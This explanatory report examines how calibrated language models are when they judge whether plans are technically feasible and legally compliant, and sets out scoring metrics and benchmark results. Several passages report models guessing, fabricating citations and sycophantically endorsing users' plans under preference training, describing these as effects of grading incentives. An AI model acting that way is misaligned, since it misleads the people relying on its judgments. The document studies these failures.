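# How well language models judge whether a proposed action is technically feasible and legally permitted

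## What is being judged, and what it means to be calibrated

Language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and write replies to requests. People ask them whether a plan can work and whether the law permits it. They ask the same of AI agents, which are systems built on language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Researchers check these judgments against expert verdicts, published experiments and the agents' own record of success and failure. They want to know how often the judgments are right, and whether the confidence attached to them reliably indicates how likely they are to be right.

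Suppose a company wants to make and sell a new electrolyte additive that slows the ageing of lithium-ion batteries. An engineer describes the plan to a model and asks if it is doable. "Doable" covers whether anyone can make the compound with present knowledge, whether the agent that will design the synthesis can do so, and whether the rules allow the company to make and sell the product. The answers can differ. A good laboratory may find the compound easy to make while the agent gets the synthesis wrong every time, and a compound that both can make may still be illegal to sell.

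### Feasible for whom, and when

Technical feasibility concerns whether anyone could carry out an action. *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026), a test set of materials-science claims, calls a claim feasible if a sufficiently skilled team with appropriate resources could achieve it using current scientific knowledge and technology. By this definition, the additive could be feasible even if it would never be profitable or this company doesn't employ the right chemists. The verdict is also a matter of opinion. Experts weigh theoretical limits, technological limits and the empirical evidence, and two specialists may differ.

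*Matter-of-Fact* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) uses "feasible" in a narrower sense, to mean roughly that the result came out as stated. It had a language model read published papers and write matched pairs of claims, one true to the paper's results and one false or clearly infeasible. A claim about the additive could be feasible in the broader sense but not in this one, because a skilled team might be able to achieve a 20% gain in battery life that did not appear in the particular experiment a paper describes.

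In both senses, the answer needs a date. A compound that nobody could synthesise ten years ago may be routine after one new technique, so whether a claim of feasibility is true depends on its date. The date also determines what evidence a judge may use. Jansen and colleagues set each claim's cut-off at the date of its source paper and allow systems to use only earlier information. Without the cut-off, a system with a search tool could find the paper and copy the result, and the test would mostly measure search rather than judgment. Filtering the search results does not fully solve this problem, because the model may have seen the paper in training. Costello and colleagues point out that even when claims are dated, whoever runs the test must make sure that the system is reasoning and not remembering.

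Whether a particular agent can carry out an action is a separate question, and the answer depends on the agent, its tools and its budget. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, use the term in-advance confidence for an agent's estimate of its chance of success before it makes an attempt, as opposed to the after-the-fact confidence it reports once it has an answer. The company needs the in-advance figure because it must decide before it buys reagents. A model that reasons at length in hidden text can solve a short task there before it states its confidence, so Barkan and colleagues switched that reasoning off when they tested models on single-step tasks.

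### What it means to comply

Regulatory compliance means that an action, document or system satisfies the legal rules that apply to it. Like feasibility, it has to be judged for a specific date, because laws change, and for a specific place.

Lawyers distinguish detailed rules from broadly worded standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses the speed limit as his example of a rule: driving faster than 65 miles per hour breaks the law and driving at 65 or less does not, whatever the circumstances. A standard forbids driving at an "unreasonable" speed and leaves open what counts as unreasonable. For the additive, one regulation might cap a named solvent at 0.1% by weight, while another might require the maker to take reasonable care that the battery is safe in ordinary use. A chemist can settle compliance with the cap by measurement, but compliance with the duty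 of care depends on a judgment about what is reasonable, which a court may have to make.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, argued that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret, both for the person deciding how to act and for the authority that later applies them. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas the authority applying a standard sets its content afterwards. Kaplow treated a law's complexity as a separate question. A rule with forty conditions may be tedious to apply, but those conditions already determine the answer.

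The distinction between rules and standards also affects how models are tested. Judging an action under a rule means finding the right provision and applying it to the facts. Judging it under a standard is closer to forecasting what a regulator or court would decide, and in most cases no court has decided. For standards, test builders therefore usually use expert opinion as the answer key. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), for example, compares models' assessments under the European Union's AI Act with legal experts' annotations. A model that closely matches such experts can still be wrong about what a court would decide, because the experts may be wrong.

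### Calibration and discrimination

A probability tells the company more about risk than a plain yes or no does, provided the number is reliable. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the statistician Dawid's 1982 example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 90% can't be called calibrated.

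The simplest measure is the signed gap between average confidence and average outcome. Write pᵢ for the stated probability in case i, and yᵢ for the outcome, 1 if the plan worked and 0 if it did not. Over N cases,

gap = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

A positive gap means overconfidence, and a negative gap means underconfidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap for fifteen models, and Barkan and colleagues calculate it the same way for agents.

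Overconfidence is different from optimism, so it matters whether a stated confidence is about the model's verdict or the proposal's success. Suppose a model judges ten proposals infeasible, each with 90% confidence, and six of them then work. The model was right in only 40% of cases, so it was overconfident in its verdicts by 50 points. It also gave each proposal a 10% chance of working when 60% of them did, so it was too pessimistic about the proposals, also by 50 points.

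Positive and negative errors can cancel in the signed gap. Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents most of that by sorting the forecasts into bins of similar confidence, taking the absolute gap in each bin, and averaging the gaps with the bins weighted by size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | average p in bin b − average y in bin b |

The choice of bins is arbitrary and can change the ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports the ECE of a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal state. On the same 842 questions, the ECE was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

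Neither measure checks whether a forecaster can tell good proposals from bad ones. That ability is discrimination, and its usual measure has the unwieldy name of area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one success and one failure at random and bet that the success had the higher rating; AUROC is how often the bet wins. In symbols, with n₊ successes and n₋ failures,

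AUROC = (pairs in which the success has the higher rating + half the tied pairs) / (n₊ · n₋)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every success was rated above every failure. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so halving every probability would ruin a good forecaster's calibration without changing its AUROC.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, use "calibration" for what this report calls discrimination, and note that the literature has both senses. So when a model is described as "poorly calibrated", readers need to check which formula was used.

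The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) score on average by stating its true belief. If the real chance of success is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q.

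### Ten proposals

Suppose a model rates each of ten proposals 90% likely to be feasible, and six succeed. The model's stated confidence is 30 percentage points higher than the success rate. Each success adds 0.01 to the Brier sum and each failure adds 0.81, for a total of 3.30 and a mean score of 0.33. Ten cases is a small sample, but if every 90% estimate were right and the outcomes were independent, bad luck would produce six or fewer successes only about 1.3% of the time.

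If the model had rated all ten proposals at 60%, it would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24, but the engineer would still not know which ones to drop. Another forecaster might give 70% to the six that succeed and 50% to the four that fail.

| Ratings | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 90% | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| All ten at 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
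| Successes at 70%, failures at 50% | +0.02 | 0.38 | 0.154 | 1 |

The forecaster in the bottom row has the worst ECE and sorts the proposals without a mistake. Its signed gap is close to zero only because it was too low on the successes and too high on the failures. It also has the best Brier score, and a decomposition that Ghosh and colleagues take from the meteorologist Murphy explains why:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

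When cases are grouped by stated probability, the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its success rate, so lower values are better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate, and higher values are better. Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the overall failure rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and depends only on the cases. The ratings of 90% score 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33, the ratings of 60% score 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the forecaster that separates the proposals scores 0.154 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.154.

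Real models can resemble the middle row. Ghosh and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with how often ten sampled answers to the same question agreed. On the 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence had a better ECE (0.037 against 0.070) but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). After recalibration, stated confidence never rose above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, so it looked accurate because it stayed near the average. These were small open models, of at most seven billion parameters, answering trivia and mathematics questions, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026, although the arithmetic applies to any system.

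A model that is well calibrated overall can also be poorly calibrated on a particular topic. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a model with an ECE of 0.045 across all its Portuguese test items but 0.312 on those about dates and times. ECE tends to be higher in small groups, which explains part of the difference, but hardly all of it. A company asking about batteries therefore needs to know how well calibrated the model is on battery questions.

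Brier scores from different tests are not directly comparable either. A forecaster who knows only the average success rate scores 0.25 when half the cases are true. On four-option questions, a guesser who always says 25% scores 0.1875, the baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use. Their ranking needs some care because they describe the models with the lowest Brier scores as the best calibrated. The forecasts concern each model's own correctness, so a more accurate model starts with a smaller uncertainty term. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and scored 0.103, while a human volunteer with internet access answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105. Their uncertainty terms are 0.143 and 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence lowered the score by about 0.10 and the model's by about 0.04. Near-equal Brier scores therefore do not show equal self-knowledge,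 although one volunteer's result cannot be generalized to other people.

### Agreement with an expert's grade

Some tests ask for a grade instead of a probability. The scale in *SFBench* runs from −2, extremely unlikely to be feasible, to +2, extremely likely. Counting exact matches would treat a near miss like a complete reversal, so Costello and colleagues use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size and corrects for chance:

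κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement observed) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

"By chance" means that each rater keeps their own mix of grades but assigns them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

If an expert grades five claims −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, a model that swaps the grades of the top two has an average squared disagreement of 0.4. Chance would give 4, so kappa is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. A model that instead swaps the grades of the best and worst claims has an average of 6.4 and a kappa of −0.6, even though both models match the expert on three of the five claims.

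Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the grades are the same. If an expert gives +2 to nineteen claims out of twenty, a model that always answers +2 agrees 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero. For this reason, Costello and colleagues chose claims spread roughly evenly over the five grades. Kappa also does not measure calibration. Their scale describes +2 as 95% confidence that the claim is feasible. A high kappa would show that a model gives +2 where the expert does, but not that 95% of those claims are feasible.

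### When to act

The company has to do something with the number. Let the plan bring a gain G if it works and a loss L if it fails, and let doing nothing bring neither. If the chance of success is p, acting is worth on average

pG − (1 − p)L

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than L/(L + G). With L = 4 and G = 1 the threshold is 0.8. A model that says 0.9 makes the plan look worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If proposals with that rating succeed only 60% of the time, the plan is worth 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0. The company followed the right rule and can expect to lose twice what it thought it would gain.

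Kalai and colleagues reach the same threshold from the other end. They propose that tests tell a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. A target of 0.8 gives a penalty of 4, the case above. (For a target of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2; the formula gives 3.)

Medical statisticians use the relation to infer preferences from behaviour. In the example of *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower, regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The ratio is again four to one, and the threshold is low because failing to act is the more harmful mistake here.

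The same method scores a forecaster by the decisions that follow from its ratings. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* argues for this because calibration and discrimination are not enough to show whether a model is useful for a decision. With the 0.8 threshold, ratings of 90% send all ten proposals ahead, and the six gains of 1 and four losses of 4 average −1.0 per proposal. Ratings of 60%, which are calibrated, avoid that loss by stopping all ten, for an average of zero. The ratings of 70% and 50% also stop all ten, but they separate the six proposals that would succeed from the four that would fail, which the company needs to gain anything. Someone who learned from past cases that this forecaster's 70% means near-certain success could go ahead with those six and earn an average of 0.6 across the ten proposals.

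The p in the rule is the chance that the whole plan succeeds, so it depends on all three questions about the additive. Suppose the model is 90% sure that the compound is feasible, 90% sure that the agent can design the synthesis if the compound is feasible, and 90% sure that the rules allow the sale. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 0.73, which is below the threshold even though each 90% figure is above it.

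G and L are rarely known precisely. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* acknowledges that in most applications nobody can measure them, and Kalai and colleagues call penalties that match real-world harm impractical for a similar reason. Rough figures are still informative. A failed synthesis may waste months of laboratory time, while an unlawful sale may bring a recall and a fine many times the profit. If the loss is nineteen times the gain, the threshold is 0.95, which is the confidence that the *SFBench* scale attaches to its top grade. If a model's 95% judgments are right only 90% of the time, a decision that appears to break even has an expected loss equal to the hoped-for gain.

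## Why feasibility and compliance judgments are hard to calibrate

Models are likely to make errors in confidence on feasibility and legal questions for several reasons. A plan depends on many conditions at once, and most plans never produce an outcome that a model could learn from. Science and law change after training ends, and developers may grade and train models in ways that reward confident answers. Some of these causes should make a model too confident that a plan will work, and others not confident enough.

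### Many conditions at once

The battery additive might need five things to go right: the synthesis works, the product is pure enough, it survives inside the cell, a supplier can deliver the starting material, and the process scales up. If the conditions are independent and each has a 0.9 chance, the chance that all five hold is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

If a plan depends on ten independent conditions, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 60%. A plan with five independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has about a 59% chance of success. A model that reports 90% for that whole plan is overconfident by about 30 points, even if it judged each step correctly. Small errors on individual steps also compound, so a model that puts each step at 95% instead of 90% would get 77% for the plan.

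Conditions in real plans are rarely independent, so the general formula uses conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B)

A chemist who gets the synthesis right will probably get the purity right too, so the two conditions are not independent. Suppose a plan needs five conditions to hold, each with probability 0.9. Even if all five estimates are correct, the plan's probability could be anywhere from 0.5, if no two failures ever coincide, to 0.9, if the conditions all hold or fail together. For n conditions with probability p each, the joint probability lies between max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) and p.

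The same formula combines the technical and legal probabilities. If the additive has a 0.8 chance of technical success and a 0.5 chance of a permit given success, the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The permit figure has to be conditional on success. If the regulator grants permits only to products that work, the overall chance of a permit is also 0.4, and a model that multiplies 0.8 by 0.4 gets 0.32 because it has counted the technical risk twice. If the company knows only the overall chances, 0.8 for success and 0.5 for a permit, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5.

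People often misjudge the probability that two things are both true. They rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy, which *Beyond Calibration* (2026) lists among the classic violations of the probability rules. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that language models also broke the rules of probability in human-like ways.

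Newer models differ in how well their judgment of a claim matches their judgments of the facts it depends on. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as reports from sources of varying reliability, and asked about the claim and the facts in separate calls. Some claims were true only if all their parts were true. On versions of these, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rated the whole claim about 5 percentage points higher than their own answers about the parts implied, for probabilities near 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated it about 8 points lower. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly consistent, with average gaps of less than 2 points across all question types.

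Breaking a plan into parts therefore does not reliably improve the estimate. When Gemini's two answers disagreed widely, the answer built from the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error. Wide disagreement is still a useful warning, because errors were larger in every model when the two answers disagreed widely. Potash put all the evidence in the prompt, so the test does not show whether a model can list the conditions a real plan depends on, which may be the harder task.

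Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested consistency by treating a model's probabilities as betting odds and calculating the profit a gambler could guarantee. In one case, a model gave 40.0% and 38.3% to two separate ranges of a stock's return, but 81.7% to the two ranges combined. For GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.0021 per unit staked on questions about a single stock. Adding questions about two stocks jointly raised the profit by 0.0024 compared with asking about each stock separately. Extra questions cannot lower this measure, so some of the rise was automatic. But inconsistency also rose with richer links between the events when the number of questions stayed the same.

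### Missing and biased feedback

Most proposed plans are never tried, so nobody learns whether they would have worked, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. The betting check can expose contradictions in forecasts about untried plans without outcome data, but it can't show that consistent forecasts are right. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

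The outcomes that do reach the public are a biased sample, because journals favour positive results. Suppose half of all attempts at some kind of synthesis succeed, and journals publish 90% of the successes but 30% of the failures. Successes then make up 0.45 out of 0.60, or 75%, of the published attempts. A model that matched the literature perfectly would say 75% when the right figure was 50%. In terms of odds,

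published odds of success = true odds × (share of successes published / share of failures published)

Legal records may have the opposite bias. Many compliance questions never reach a court, because the company drops the plan, settles with the regulator, or goes ahead without anyone objecting. Suppose 5% of products break a rule, and published decisions cover 40% of those and 1% of the lawful ones. About 68% of the published decisions would then concern unlawful products. A model that estimated the violation rate from these decisions would greatly overestimate the chance that an ordinary product breaks the rule.

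These figures are invented, and a model can do better than copy the frequencies in its training text, because that text also includes textbooks, regulations and discussions of publication bias. A result from Kalai and colleagues helps to show when this should help. They showed that base models, which have only learned to predict text, must make mistakes on arbitrary facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Regularities such as spelling do not have this problem. Whether the additive dissolves in a given solvent depends largely on chemistry that recurs throughout the literature, whereas how one agency treated one unusual application is more like a birthday. This is an analogy, because the theorem does not directly cover untried plans.

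### Changes after training

A model's training text has a cutoff date, but the company needs to know what is feasible and lawful now. Suppose a model's yes-or-no verdicts on a set of regulations were 95% accurate when training ended, and changes in the law then reverse the right answer in 10% of cases. If the changes are unrelated to the model's mistakes, its accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If its stated confidence is still 95%, it is now overconfident by 9 percentage points.

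Scientific change is more likely to make an old model too pessimistic about feasibility, because old techniques rarely stop working when new ones arrive. Legal change can make its compliance judgments too permissive or too strict, since a regulator may tighten the limit on a solvent or grant an exemption.

An out-of-date model could stay calibrated by lowering its confidence to allow for the time that has passed, or it could search for the current rules. Search helps, but Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search fails to settle the question. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites 2025 research that found fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Access to a legal database did not eliminate fabrication in those tools, though they are older than the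 current ones.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests teach models to guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or for "I don't know". If a model's answer has a chance p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

expected score for "I don't know" = 0

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. On a yes-or-no question about feasibility, a coin toss earns half a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A model that guesses can therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits what it doesn't know, and developers use such scores to choose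 data, training methods and models.

The incentive to guess depends somewhat on the question format. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a random guess always has a positive expected score on a multiple-choice question, whereas guessing on an open question has one only if the model has some information about the answer. The incentive also explains guessing better than it explains inflated probabilities. A grader who checks only the verdict gives the same mark whether the model said it was 55% or 95% sure, so this grading neither punishes overconfidence nor directly rewards it.

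Later experiments found the overconfidence that the argument predicts. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. When the rule was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per mistake, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

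The same experiment showed how scoring by accuracy can discourage a useful fix. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Without a stated scoring rule, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so the more cautious version would rank lower on an ordinary leaderboard. With one point deducted per mistake, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

These results show that models guess too often, but they don't show that grading is the cause. Naboulsi came closer to testing the cause by asking twelve versions of open models, saved at different stages of training, 900 questions and counting the citations they made up. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication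 in the post-trained models but not in the base models. However, Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most under the conditions that most encouraged it, and that pattern did not appear. The post-trained models may have made up citations simply because they were following the instruction to provide them. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to settle whether grading causes the guessing.

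*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. This is direct evidence that incentives affect guessing, but the tests included mathematics problems with known answers. Answers to such problems are easier to reward correctly than judgments about untried plans.

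*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better grading can't solve the problem because a language model can't detect when its answer lacks a factual basis. On this view, even a model trained to abstain would only be repeating a learned pattern of words. But a learned pattern is good enough for calibration if it appears more often when the model is wrong, and the abstention experiment suggests that models can learn such a pattern. Kalai and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward chosen outputs, so at least some models have usable information about their own uncertainty.

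Calibration is also hard in practice because users rarely state a penalty for mistakes, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 article. A model that abstains correctly when told that a wrong answer loses 9 points may still guess when an engineer just asks whether a plan will work.

### Agreement with the user's plan

Developers also train language models on people's preferences between pairs of replies. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply people prefer, and developers then adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer to hear that their plans are good, the language model may learn to agree with them.

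A simple calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a reply earns one point for a correct verdict on a plan, plus a bonus b if it endorses the plan. If the plan has a chance p of working, an endorsement earns p + b on average and a rejection earns 1 − p. Endorsing therefore pays whenever

p > (1 − b)/2

If raters give a model one point for a correct verdict on a plan, it maximizes its expected score by endorsing plans that are more than 50% likely to work. If they also give it a bonus of 0.4 points for endorsing a plan, whether or not the plan works, that threshold falls to 30%. If they can check only half the verdicts, and give no point for correctness on the rest, it falls to 10%. Feasibility questions are especially prone to this effect because a rater can rarely run a proposed synthesis before choosing a reply.

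Available evidence supports parts of this mechanism. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn the same preference. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about which citations were real. The model scored post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A rater who counts sources without checking them would make the same mistake. Neither source tested what happens when a user clearly wants a plan to work, although there are real cases of chatbots endorsing users' ideas.

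Preference training can also make models more accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which preference training made models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories less often, presumably because raters could recognise those errors. Expert raters should be less likely to reward a wrong verdict on a synthesis. On legal questions, raters may prefer caution. In the calculation above, a penalty of 0.4 for endorsing a plan would lead the model to reject any plan with less than a 70% chance of being lawful.

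### Calibration on ordinary questions

*Confidence Bench*, released in July 2026, measures the combined effect of these pressures on questions with known answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that models could not have trained on them. Fifty test spatial reasoning, fifty require precise arithmetic, fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text, and fifty ask for something practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was correct.

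Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. To allow for differences in accuracy, the table also gives the score each model would have had if it had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its average accuracy | ECE |
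|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no more useful than giving its average accuracy for every question, and Flash-Lite's was much worse. Flash-Lite mostly gave probabilities of about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were right more often when it gave higher probabilities. It was slightly underconfident on all four types of question.

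ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated, but they base this on Flash-Lite, a small model that did worse than older Gemini models. Among the larger models in the table, each newer version had a better Brier score than the one before. Their own figures contain a better example: Claude Opus 4.5 had a higher ECE than Opus 4.1, even though its Brier score was lower. More reasoning did not always help either. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one.

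The unknowable questions are the most similar to questions about an untried plan, because the model has no way to find the answer. The best models usually gave 25% confidence on these and were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. But the prompt had told them that 25 means a random guess among four options, and an engineer who asks whether the additive will work gives the model no such figure.

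## Tests of technical feasibility against expert and published verdicts

No one yet knows whether an untried plan will work, so researchers who test feasibility judgments need a substitute for the correct answer. *SFBench*, by Costello and colleagues, uses the verdicts of specialists, while *Matter-of-Fact*, by Jansen and colleagues, uses the results of published papers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for both under its Scientific Feasibility (SciFy) programme. The agency has also run timed contests between teams that build systems to judge feasibility.

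### New claims graded by specialists

Costello and colleagues recruited ten materials scientists, who wrote 197 claims: 61 about lightweight aerospace alloys, 60 about thin-film semiconductors, 47 about lithium-ion batteries and 29 about A15 superconductors, a family of compounds with the same crystal structure. The claims are new, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Fewer than 10% started from a language model's draft. Each scientist graded their own claims on the scale from −2 to +2 and explained the grades. A grade of −1 or +1 means moderate doubts, and 0 means no strong argument either way.

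One claim is that alloys of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum with the A15 structure superconduct, meaning that they carry current without resistance, at temperatures up to 5.18 kelvin (about −268°C). The specialist graded it −2 because conventional superconductivity is very unlikely to survive in alloys that could consist of up to 80% magnetic elements. Iron, cobalt and nickel are all magnetic at that temperature, and magnetic fluctuations break up the pairs of electrons that carry current in a conventional superconductor. The claim sounds plausible because many A15 compounds do superconduct and 5.18 looks like a measured value.

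A model probably can't look up this particular alloy, so to reach the same verdict it has to combine facts about the elements with a theory of how superconductors work. The specialist's argument rules out only conventional superconductivity, but the claim covers any kind, and some known unconventional superconductors contain a lot of iron. The specialist presumably thought unconventional superconductivity too unlikely in this alloy to matter.

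Feasible claims were harder to write than infeasible ones. An author could make a claim infeasible by raising the share of some element until an alloy turned brittle and then proposing a use that needs a flexible metal. New feasible claims tended to be either obviously feasible or impossible to agree on without an experiment. One claim graded +2 is that an aluminium alloy containing tiny stable particles can keep its grains at 10 microns or less while a manufacturer stretches it to more than four times its length. The specialist explained that commercial alloys already have grains that small, and that the particles give no reason to expect larger ones. *SFBench* is therefore likely to contain few plans that look doubtful but would work, which are the ones a company would most like a model to recognise.

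A second specialist graded every claim independently. When one specialist's grade was positive and the other's was negative, the claim's author revised the wording, and also the grade if the comments warranted it. The second specialist then graded the new version. Quadratic weighted kappa between the two rose from 0.56 to 0.74. Some of that rise must come from clearer wording, and some probably comes from persuasion, because authors saw the reviewer's comments before they changed their grades. A third specialist who read only the final text might agree with the answer key at a kappa below 0.74.

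Costello and colleagues also found that expertise is narrow. A specialist in superconductors is unlikely to be reliable on alloys, and people in the same subfield could not always judge each other's claims. They therefore told claim writers to write claims that another specialist could reasonably assess, which keeps the most specialised questions out of the test.

### Repeatable answers and agreement with experts

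Costello and colleagues first gave the claims to o1, o3 and GPT-5, three models that OpenAI has since replaced. Each model received written instructions and a few worked examples, and had no web search. Kappa rose with each newer model but stayed below the specialists' agreement with each other.

The specialists' 0.74 isn't an upper limit for a model. Suppose that each expert's grade equals the shared opinion of the profession plus an independent error of typical size. If two such experts have a kappa of r with each other, a system that reported the shared opinion exactly would have a kappa with either of them of

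2r / (1 + r)

which is 0.85 when r is 0.74. A model could thus match the answer key better than a second specialist does without knowing anything that the profession doesn't.

Costello and colleagues had each model answer three times and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well its answers matched one another. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.91 for o1, 0.81 for o3 and 0.90 for GPT-5. The most repeatable model, o1, agreed least with the specialists. In an extreme case, a model that gave +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 in every run to claims the expert had graded −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 would have an alpha of 1 and a kappa of −1. An engineer who gets the same verdict three times can tell that it isn't random, but a systematic mistake would also repeat.

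Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. If claims are spread evenly over the five grades, a model that grades each one a step too high, except those already at +2, has a kappa of 0.8. So does a model that grades each one a step too low, except those at −2. That is higher than the specialists' kappa with each other, yet each model is wrong about 80% of the claims, the first too optimistic and the second too pessimistic. A company would waste money on bad plans if it used the first model and miss good ones if it used the second.

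Kappa also does not measure calibration, because the answer key contains no laboratory outcomes. The middle of the scale is especially hard to read as a probability because the instructions told models to score each plausible meaning of an ambiguous claim and combine the scores according to how likely each meaning was. A claim that is certain to work at high pressure and certain to fail at low pressure could therefore get a 0, the same score as a claim about which nothing is known.

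Explanations offer another way to check a verdict. Costello and colleagues had specialists rate systems' explanations in five categories for correctness and five for completeness. With S as the rating from 1 to 5 and k as the number of claims, each score is

C = Σ (S − 1) / 4k

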